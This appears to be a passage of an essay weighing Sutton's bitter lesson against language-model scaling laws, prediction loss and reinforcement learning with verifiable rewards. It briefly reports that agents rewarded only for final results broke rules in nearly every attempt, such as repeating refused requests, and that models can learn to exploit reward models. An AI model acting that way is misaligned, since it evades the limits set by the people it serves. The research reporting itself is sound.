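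None of these models trained on the correct answers, though researchers needed them to find out which system was better. This is evidence against the claim that general methods need an outcome score to beat hand-built knowledge. It comes from common sense, an area Gary Marcus had considered too open-ended for the bitter lesson.

### The scaling laws

In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell in a remarkably regular way. When only one resource was scarce, they could describe the loss by

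$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ is the computation, measured in days of work by a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. A loss of 3 therefore falls to 2.67, and a second tenfold increase lowers it to 2.38. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before and lowers the loss slightly less, but the trend held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

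These curves convinced many people that language models were an example of the bitter lesson. They also led Kaplan's group to mistakenly recommend spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. With ten times the computation, the model would be about five times larger but would be trained on less than twice as much text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with a formula that treats model size and text together:

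$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people could have continued the text in more than one way. The other terms are the loss added by limits on the model's size and on the amount of training text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of about 1.99. Hoffmann's group used roughly the same computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a lower loss, 1.94, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. Hoffmann's group concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

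The formula also implies a limit to what more computation can do alone. Even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.85. Only more or better text reduces the last term.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data behind the 2022 formula and got noticeably different constants, but their results led to similar advice. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that companies now train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as the 2022 rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once people are using it. They also cite evidence that training dozens of times on a small, carefully filtered collection works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

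### What a lower loss is worth

The loss would matter little if it didn't go along with abilities people want. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* found that it does, at least across the public models of the time. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plots average benchmark scores against how well each model compresses text, and the points lie close to a straight line. (Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a program can store a predictable word in less space.)

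Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

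OpenAI's figures come from a small sample, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that they may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. A sentence with a total loss of 12 nats averages 2 nats per token if a model splits it into six tokens, but 1.5 if the model splits it into eight. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, makes the same point about comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word. But Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also fell much faster in 2026, so a quirk of OpenAI's sample is unlikely to explain the whole change.

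Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published those figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agrees that the loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure what later training adds. The table gives his figures as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article by 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The losses of the two companies' models are on different scales.

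| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4o, predicted text better and scored 10 points higher, apparently because of its better prediction. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same prediction loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which includes training on problems with checkable answers. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that the loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

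Over a longer period, too, models without "reasoning" training kept improving, but more slowly. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. These figures don't isolate the effect of learning to predict text, because developers also trained the slower-improving models on human ratings and example answers.

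The loss also doesn't show which abilities will appear. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Someone who needs a particular ability, such as drafting a sound contract, can't tell from the loss whether a model has it.

### Better algorithms and better data

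Sutton attributes the bitter lesson to the falling price of computation. A price that halves every two years falls by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Software seems to be improving much faster than that.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, or even months, so they put all models and benchmarks on one scale. A model with capability $C$ should get a score of

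$$\sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big)$$

on a benchmark of difficulty $D$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates good models from bad ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. Since many models share some benchmarks, the method can compare an old model with a new one that never took the same test. Ho's group then combined the capabilities with estimates of how much computation each model's training had used. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the work, the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. After three years, one machine could do what had taken 216.

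Kaplan agrees that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, well below what outsiders had assumed. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

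This challenges the view that cheaper chips explain most of the progress, but it is less of a problem for Sutton, who accepts clever algorithms as long as they scale with computation. A better optimiser, for example, contains no theory of grammar or geography. But if clever general algorithms are part of the explanation, much of the progress comes from researchers' ideas, and the lesson only rules out ideas about a particular domain.

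Algorithms and computation are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves only 10% in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A researcher with a small computer might throw that idea away. Finding good ideas takes computation too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

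$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computation for experiments})^{0.45}.$$

Doubling the computation for experiments then speeds up progress by about 37%, even if the final training run gets no larger. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The compute-and-data reading can therefore be consistent with the efficiency figures if "compute" includes all the computation a laboratory uses, not just the final training run.

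However, a laboratory that tries a thousand changes to its training method needs a score to tell which ones helped. The prediction loss provides a precise one within hours at almost no cost. If the only test were whether a model's users succeeded at their jobs a year later, the experiments would be nearly useless, however cheap the computation. This supports the verifiability reading, but the argument depends on how quickly the score is available, not on whether it measures outcomes.

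The loss is less useful for choosing training text. A model trained on a million copies of one sentence will predict that sentence almost perfectly but be useless for anything else. Patel and Han therefore compared text collections from 2019 to 2025 using ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, instead of the loss. They trained small models with each year's best public method on each year's best public collection. At the largest size they trained, better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

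Together these gains come to a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. A sixfold gain every year would come to nearly 47,000 over the same period. The studies measured different things, since Patel and Han looked only at pretraining, in runs of $10^{19}$ operations, while Ho's figures cover leading models after all their training. But the gap is a good reason not to credit the sixfold figure to text prediction alone. Patel and Han also doubt that their result carries over to large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text. They think the main benefit of new model designs was making huge training runs possible.

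GPT-2's training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so human judgments helped select it. Newer collections start from the whole web and use a trained classifier to pick text that is likely to improve a model's performance. In both cases, somebody applied a proxy score to the documents before training began. This partly answers Sonya Huang's question to Sutton and Javed about whether the loss curve shows which data is good. The curve can help, but only after people have decided which held-out text or benchmark matters.

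### Whether a language model has anything to be right about

In 2025, Sutton objected to Patel that language models have no ground truth, not that the loss is too crude. When a model answers a user, it gets no feedback about the right answer, and whatever the user says next won't change its weights. Patel pointed to next-token prediction, where a model does adjust to unexpected tokens.

They were talking about different stages, pretraining and ordinary use. During pretraining, the training process compares every guess with a recorded answer and adjusts the model when it is wrong. In ordinary use the weights are fixed, and Sutton's description is accurate. His complaint is a serious one about systems that have to adapt to a new employer or a new city, but it doesn't show that pretraining lacks a signal.

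Sutton also said that these models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The two kinds of prediction can overlap, though. If a chemist's notes read "I added the acid and the paper turned red", a model that predicts "red" has predicted both the chemist's words and the event. But the model depends on the chemist having written honest notes, and it can't add a different liquid to see what happens. A model may also learn many facts about an activity from text and still be unable to do it.

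Patel then made what seems to be his best argument, that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point for learning from experience. If a pretrained model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts should give about ten successes to learn from. A model that starts with random weights would produce gibberish and probably never succeed. Sutton answered that a starting point has to be prior knowledge *of* something, and that without a goal there is no truth for that knowledge to be about. Patel's example was the mathematics Olympiad, where there clearly is a goal. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but thought mathematics too different from the empirical world for the example to prove much.

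His other reply, also made in his essay, was that researchers who start from human knowledge get attached to it and lose to those who start without it. AlphaGo's defeat by AlphaGo Zero fits this well. But AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because even a random game of Go eventually has a winner. Random typing doesn't eventually produce a working tax program, so the human starting point may be much harder to do without here.

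### The supply of text

Sutton's view of language models as both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson depends on the limited supply of human writing. He told Patel in 2025 that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, and that this would be another instance of the lesson.

Synthetic data might postpone this, but Sutton called it "a big mistake" on the Sequoia Capital podcast. His reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or any program people write to imitate it. Javed's example was a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Experts would have to work out how echoes behave around the drone before anyone could generate useful training data for it. They wouldn't have to if the drone learned from its own flights.

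Huang objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust the result on real roads. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and repair it each time it differed from reality. He and Sutton don't reject simulation, but they want the agent to learn its own simulator from experience, so that it can correct mistakes without waiting for a person to notice them.

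The objection is persuasive for both of Sutton's examples, drones and what is going on in another person's mind. It is weaker for text that computation can improve. A program can multiply two large numbers and write out the steps correctly, and a model that reads a million such examples learns something true that no person wrote. SimpleFold also benefited from training on protein predictions made by earlier programs, though it came close to, but did not match, the system it had mostly learned from.

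Sutton's forecast is still unresolved, though the recent figures don't look like those of a field that has run out of text. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses fell faster in 2026 than before, whereas a hard limit on text should have made them level off. But neither company has explained how much of this came from synthetic data, better filtering or new algorithms. OpenAI's sample also consists of code, so adding more code to the training text could account for some of its improvement. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, but they warn that if it adds little, pretraining will lose its main source of progress, because filtering the same web brings only limited gains.

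### Human writing as built-in knowledge

Anna Rogers thinks the problem is more fundamental than the supply of text. In her ICLR Blogposts article, she argues that scaling has increased AI's dependence on handcrafted knowledge, which now enters through training text instead of rules. She thinks games misled people because a chess program can choose which positions to study, and all its information is equally reliable. Language models, by contrast, learn from text that people had to write, and its quality depends on why they wrote it.

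She compares selecting training text to suit particular benchmarks with the old practice of writing hundreds of rules. Labs now gather hundreds of examples of each kind of sentence, where programmers once wrote a pattern for it. This works for common cases because a few patterns make up most of language. No sample covers the long tail of rare patterns, and nobody knows which ones are missing.

Rogers is right that the dependence exists. Her argument succeeds against Sutton's 2026 wording, which contrasts scaling with computation and scaling with "human input", because trillions of words are a great deal of human input. It is less convincing against his 2019 essay, which warned only about researchers' own knowledge, since the people who wrote the web were not trying to design an AI system. The human work also scales differently. A person had to enter each fact into the common-sense database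 Cyc in a form the program could use, whereas successive language models can be trained on the same encyclopedia without anyone rewriting it.

Selecting training text to suit a benchmark is a harder case, because researchers are using their own idea of what the system should know. If they choose arithmetic examples because a benchmark tests arithmetic, their method is somewhere between general and hand-built. Rogers doesn't think people can avoid this. When a system has to model human knowledge, and not only physics or logic, she expects that progress will always need new contributions from people, and she wants the field to reward them.

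Andrej Karpathy's *Animals vs Ghosts*, published on 1 October 2025, responds to Sutton's interview. Karpathy notes that researchers at the leading laboratories use "bitter lesson pilled" to mean that an approach benefits from added computation for free, and that they take it for granted that language models qualify, because of the scaling laws. He found it amusing that Sutton, who wrote the essay, disagreed, but he also thought Sutton had a point. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he conceded that the leading models contain no single clean algorithm that could be released into the world to run on its own, since people shape the training text, the later fine-tuning and the rewards.

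But Karpathy doubted Sutton's alternatives. Go is a closed game with fixed rules, so AlphaZero's success there is weak evidence about learning from scratch in the real world. Animals don't learn from scratch either. A newborn zebra can run within an hour or so of birth, far too soon to have learned by trial and error. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* summarises Karpathy's view that most of this ability comes from evolution. For Karpathy, pretraining on human text is a crude but practical substitute for evolution. It produces "ghosts", his name for imitations of human writing, and he leaves open whether they will differ from animals as planes differ from birds.

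The comparison with evolution supports Sutton in one way, because evolution has an outcome score. Animals that fail to survive leave no offspring, so the zebra owes its abilities to trial and error, though over hundreds of millions of years rather than one lifetime. Pretraining is remarkable because it gave machines a useful starting point without nearly as many trials.

### If prediction counts, and if it doesn't

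Whether language models refute the verifiability reading depends on what counts as an evaluation signal. If prediction loss counts, the models fully satisfy the reading's condition, since few signals are easier to compute or more plentiful. But so would any general method that learns from a large store of recorded data, such as stock prices, so the condition rules out almost nothing. It also differs little from the compute-and-data reading, because each extra page of text adds both data and signal. And it gives no reason to expect trouble with business plans, since there are plenty of them to predict.

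If only outcome scores count as evaluation signals, the reading makes a definite claim, and pretraining is a counterexample to it. Language models overtook compiled knowledge bases at common sense before anyone trained them on right answers to the test. Outcomes had already filtered the text to some extent, since programmers tend to publish code that runs, editors reject bad articles, and Reddit users upvote pages they like. This probably explains part of why imitation works so well. But the web also contains broken code and a lot of nonsense, and a model gets the same credit for predicting these as for predicting good text. The filtering is at most a very weak outcome score, and if it counted, almost every human record would qualify.

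Training on outcomes may affect how quickly and how broadly language models improve. GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well, but o3, which had more training on outcomes, was far more capable. A business plan in the training text usually comes without any record of whether the business survived, so a model can learn to write a typical plan without learning which kind makes money. Adding the outcomes would help, but the laboratory would need a record of what happened to each company, which doesn't exist yet for a plan written today.

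## Mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer

A program can check the answer to a sum at once, or run code against a set of tests, whereas nobody can know today whether a new business plan will make money. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses these automatic checks to train a language model after pretraining. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program marks each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the answers that passed.

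Lambert's lecture on the technique, *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, gives two typical tasks. One is to add up all the primes below 20, and the answer passes if the final number is 77. The other is to write a function that returns any Fibonacci number, and the code passes if it returns 55 for the tenth. Laboratories use the same algorithms when the score comes from people's preferences, so only the source of the score is new.

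### One group of eight answers

The best-known version is group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each answer with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, the "advantage" of that answer is

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

Suppose a model answers the question about primes eight times and gets 77 three times. The mean score is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct answer has an advantage of

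$$\frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx 1.29,$$

and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.77. Training then raises the probability of every token in the three correct answers, with a weight of 1.29, and lowers the probability of every token in the other five, with a weight of 0.77. The two sides balance, since three times 1.29 and five times 0.77 both come to about 3.87. If only one of the eight answers had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rare success counts for more.

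The procedure also limits how far one update can go, which is called clipping. With a common limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.40 gets no further credit once that probability rises above 0.48.

This is a crude way to assign credit, since an answer that reaches 77 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the full reward. It works because good steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, and training averages over many groups.

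If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes this as blindness at both ends of the success rate. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, 94% of its groups of eight will contain both passes and failures. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups will contain a success.

A perfect verifier is therefore useless to a model that never gets anything right. In mathematics and code, pretraining supplies the initial ability. Lambert reports that, according to several sources, this kind of training became practical only with the models of about 2024. By then, test suites and answer keys had existed for decades, and researchers had built the first proof checkers in the late 1960s. As in chess, the score existed long before the general method could use it, so the timing favours the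 compute-and-data reading.

### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but published little about how the model was trained. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its training method. R1-Zero, an experimental version, is more interesting for the bitter lesson. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without first showing it worked solutions. A program rewarded it for a correct final answer and for using the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to write long chains of reasoning before answering.

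DeepSeek didn't use a reward model for R1-Zero's reasoning, because a system in training can learn to exploit one. It also tried AlphaZero's kind of tree search but couldn't make it scale, partly because a text can continue in many more ways than a chess game. DeepSeek did first train the released version of R1 on some worked examples, which made its answers easier to read.

Nobody wrote rules of algebra into R1-Zero or chose demonstrations to teach it a style of reasoning. People supplied the pretraining text and the problems with their answers. The reinforcement learning took 100,000 graphics processor (GPU) hours, which was 3.75% of the computation for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). This small addition made a large difference, which is good evidence that an outcome score is valuable when the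 model already knows a lot.

### The curve and its ceiling

Khatri's group then asked what happens when a laboratory keeps adding computation at this stage. In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 problems they had held back from the same collection. The share of correct answers, $R$, followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

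$C$ is the computation and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is.

As an invented example, suppose a model initially solves 30% of the problems, the ceiling is 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 2,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 1. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the model solves 45%. Ten times as much computation raises this to about 57%, and another tenfold increase adds less than three percentage points.

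The group tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. For a model with 8 billion parameters, their best recipe had an estimated ceiling of 61%.

Changes other than adding computation raised the ceiling on performance. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A much larger model surpassed the small one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. The scoring method was the same throughout, so an easily computed outcome score alone didn't determine how good the models could get.

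One possible reason for a ceiling is the limited supply of problems. In these experiments, more computation meant going through the same 53,000 or so problems again. Cheaper computation doesn't supply new problems, just as it doesn't supply new labelled photographs. Khatri's group left the effect of adding problems to future work.

They named one of their findings after Sutton's essay. Some training recipes did better than others in small runs but worse in large ones, so a researcher with little computation could easily pick the wrong method. But the comparison was between general algorithms, not between learning and hand-built knowledge.

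The ceiling is also less certain than the good fit suggests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler rule in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}}).$$

Both fit the data extremely well. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. The simpler rule must eventually fail, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. But most training runs stop long before the S-curve flattens, so no one can tell from those runs alone how near the ceiling is.

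### Rewards from a coin toss

If this training works because the score is correct, it should fail when the score is meaningless. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from true rewards.

The effect was much weaker elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, notes that two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. It lists three competing explanations.

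Shao's group pointed to clipping, which limits how much each update can change a token's probability. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, but the limits don't affect all tokens equally. If a token has a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.72 restricts it. A likely token can therefore rise more freely than it can fall, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. This model tended to reason in a style resembling computer code, which happened to suit the test.

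Others suspect that the model had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch such a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) avoided this problem by using newly generated calculations that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards produced steady progress, random ones made training unstable, and inverted ones made performance collapse.

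The third explanation is that the gains depend on how strong the model already is. Its supporters found gains outside the Qwen family and calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also disputes that contamination fully explains the gains, because its experiments trained on problems from sources that Qwen's developers don't list among their own. It argues that the random updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

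*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the puzzle to test for ability that a model has but doesn't reliably use. One experiment replaced the question with random text and assigned rewards by coin toss. The results depended heavily on whether the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. That instruction is enough to draw out some mathematical behaviour, which a few updates can then reinforce by chance.

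These experiments weaken one common argument for the verifiability reading. A rise on a benchmark after training with a verifier doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the verifier, since some of the rise might have happened anyway. True rewards still did best, and only they worked reliably on the new calculations. So the results don't show that a model can learn something new without a meaningful score.

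### Wrong answers and unreliable tests

Shao's group had also trained a model on answers that were supposed to be wrong, and it performed within 5% of a model trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked those answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised a correct answer written in a different form.

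After they removed these examples, training on wrong answers gave results 8 to 10% worse than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding the model for any answer in the right format. When they used a random number as the "correct" answer to each problem, the model ended up worse than before training.

The wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could reproduce them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers. When given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than the untrained model, while the model trained on correct answers solved more.

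Zhu and Kang repeated the test with mistakes people had made by accident. They checked 600 examples from a popular collection of database questions, each paired with a query that should answer it, and found errors in 372. After they corrected the errors by hand, five models learned 5.7 to 12.1% better from the same 600 examples. An algorithm designed to cope with bad labels didn't close the gap. On mathematics problems with half the answers wrong, neither it nor four other improved algorithms matched ordinary training on correct answers. This supports the verifiability reading, because better algorithms couldn't make up for a poor score, though a modest amount of human work could.

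Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, however, reached a more reassuring conclusion about unreliable verifiers in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (April 2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs, each with three tests. The model's average score was about 0.49 before training and 0.89 after training with reliable tests. They then reversed all the test results for a group of answers with probability $p$, swapping passes and failures.

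| Chance of reversal | Average push, compared with reliable tests | Loss in final score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20% | 90 to 60% | less than 1 point |
| 25% | 50% | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 40% | 2.0 points |
| 40% or more | 20% or less | substantial |

The middle column follows from the formula for the advantage. In the group of eight, reversing the results gives the three correct answers −1.29 instead of +1.29, and the five wrong ones +0.77 instead of −0.77. On average the push is therefore

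$$(1-p)a_i + p(-a_i) = (1-2p)\,a_i,$$

ignoring clipping. It gets weaker as errors become more common, but it points the right way as long as the tests are right more than half the time. At 50% it disappears.

The losses are estimates from only 90 test problems and a few runs. At a reversal rate of 20%, for example, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Scattered errors seemed to do more harm than errors that reversed whole groups. The final score was 0.85 when 10% of individual test results were reversed and 0.88 when 10% of whole groups were. When a small language model guessed the test results instead of running the code, the score peaked at 0.70 and then fell.

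The two studies are easier to reconcile because they used different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model met a problem, so a mistake in one round could cancel out in the next. In Zhu and Kang's study, the wrong answers stayed the same, so the model was rewarded for the same mistake every time. The first result weakens any version of the verifiability reading that requires scores to be nearly error-free. The second shows that the error rate alone is a poor guide to whether a score is good enough.

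### When the check is exact

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite case, a verifier that makes no errors. The model had to explain why a security policy had blocked or allowed a request by naming a set of facts that forced the decision, including every relevant fact and no others. A program could compute every correct answer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on larger models' solutions got 53% right. Reinforcement learning with the exact score changed how it approached the task but added only three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

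The training lasted only 25 steps, so this is weak evidence about what a longer run would achieve. A simple hand-written algorithm solves the task perfectly by removing one fact at a time and checking whether the rest still suffice. A model trained on 2,000 examples of this algorithm at work scored 92% on the original policy but 48% on three policies it had not seen. On those new policies, Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model with no special training, got all 47 cases right after a one-sentence instruction. The copied procedure helped on the original policy but did not generalise, much as Sutton would expect of hand-built knowledge.

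An exact check can also leave out part of what people want. Li and Shi trained agents on customer-service and system-administration tasks, rewarding only the final result. The agents solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt, for example by repeating a request that someone had just refused. When a program also penalised each forbidden action, violations became rare and the success rate did not fall.

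### Training without an outside checker

Some methods use no external verifier. A model can answer a question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Suppose it gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. The majority of 15 attempts will be right about 79% of the time, so rewarding agreement with the majority usually rewards the correct answer. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 21% of the time, and training will mostly reinforce the wrong answer.

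*TR-ICRL* (2026) tested a version in which the model receives the reward as a message and tries again, while its weights stay fixed. Rewards based on the majority answer worked better than arbitrary ones. Even arbitrary rewards worked better than none, perhaps because the model usually got the hard questions wrong, and being told it was wrong made it reconsider them. Another approach simply trains a model to be more certain of each token it writes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites work in which this training substantially improved reasoning without any verifiable feedback.

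Such results count against the claim that improvement always requires an outcome score. But these methods depend on the model giving the correct answer more often than any single wrong one, and they provide no way to detect when this stops being true. They are most convincing as ways to make existing ability more reliable. The rules of the game determined the winner, so AlphaZero could learn that a popular move loses, whereas a majority vote would have kept that move.

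### Proofs that experts had to read

Comparing final numbers works for school problems but not for research mathematics, where the result is an argument that may run to a hundred pages. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and warned that they were hard to verify without expert review. Cheaper computation helps least in such cases, because scoring an attempt requires a specialist with time to read it.

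The alternative is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, with steps so small that a program can check each one. Checking takes little compute, but translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to take experts months or years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly this changed. In May 2026 Meta published a computer translation of 26 mathematics textbooks, but the translation was full of errors. In early September a large team of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the result. By November the same job took 30 hours.

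In the earlier cost formula, $h$ for a proof used to be mostly an expert's time. It is now mainly computation, so it should fall as computation gets cheaper. General methods helped create this signal, which complicates the verifiability reading, because that reading usually treats a scalable signal as something a field either has or lacks. A defender can answer that the translating models were good at code partly because they had trained on code that a program could test. That is likely, but a field that lacks a scalable signal may still acquire one.

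### Whether Lean guided the search

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics. Its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. They had also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, and had proved that some of the central theories of particle physics exist in a strict mathematical sense. The dates come from a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*:

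| Result | Model produces the proof | Formal version complete |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 9 September | 16 October |
| Existence of quantum chromodynamics | 18 September | 16 October |
| Disproof of the exponential time hypothesis | 16 October | 17 October |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 18 October | 19 October |

In all four cases the formal version came after the original proof. Lean therefore seems to have confirmed these proofs, not guided the search for them as the rules of Go guided AlphaGo Zero. The gap of more than five weeks for Yang–Mills theory is particularly hard to reconcile with a search that depended on a formal check at every step. Still, the dates don't rule out that the models tested smaller pieces along the way.

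Other results point in the same direction. OpenAI announced hundreds of results on 6 October, and only about a third came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine. In May, OpenAI published a disproof of Paul Erdős's famous conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. A general-purpose reasoning model produced the disproof, not a system built to search through proof strategies, and outside mathematicians checked it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, explains that the company tries its models on open research problems during development, which is also how it found the May result.

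What scored the models' attempts during training is a different question, and the order of events can't answer it. Three arrangements would fit the dates equally well:

- A program may have compared final answers on easier problems, and the resulting skill may have carried over to proofs.
- Lean may have scored practice proofs during training, even though the models later wrote their discoveries in ordinary language.
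- Another model may have graded written arguments, with or without formal checks.

The second possibility would fit the verifiability reading best. The first would fit it less well, because the models would have done outstanding work on a kind of task that no verifier had scored. Andrej Karpathy expected such generalisation to be weaker than direct training. In either case, prediction loss alone would not account for the discoveries.

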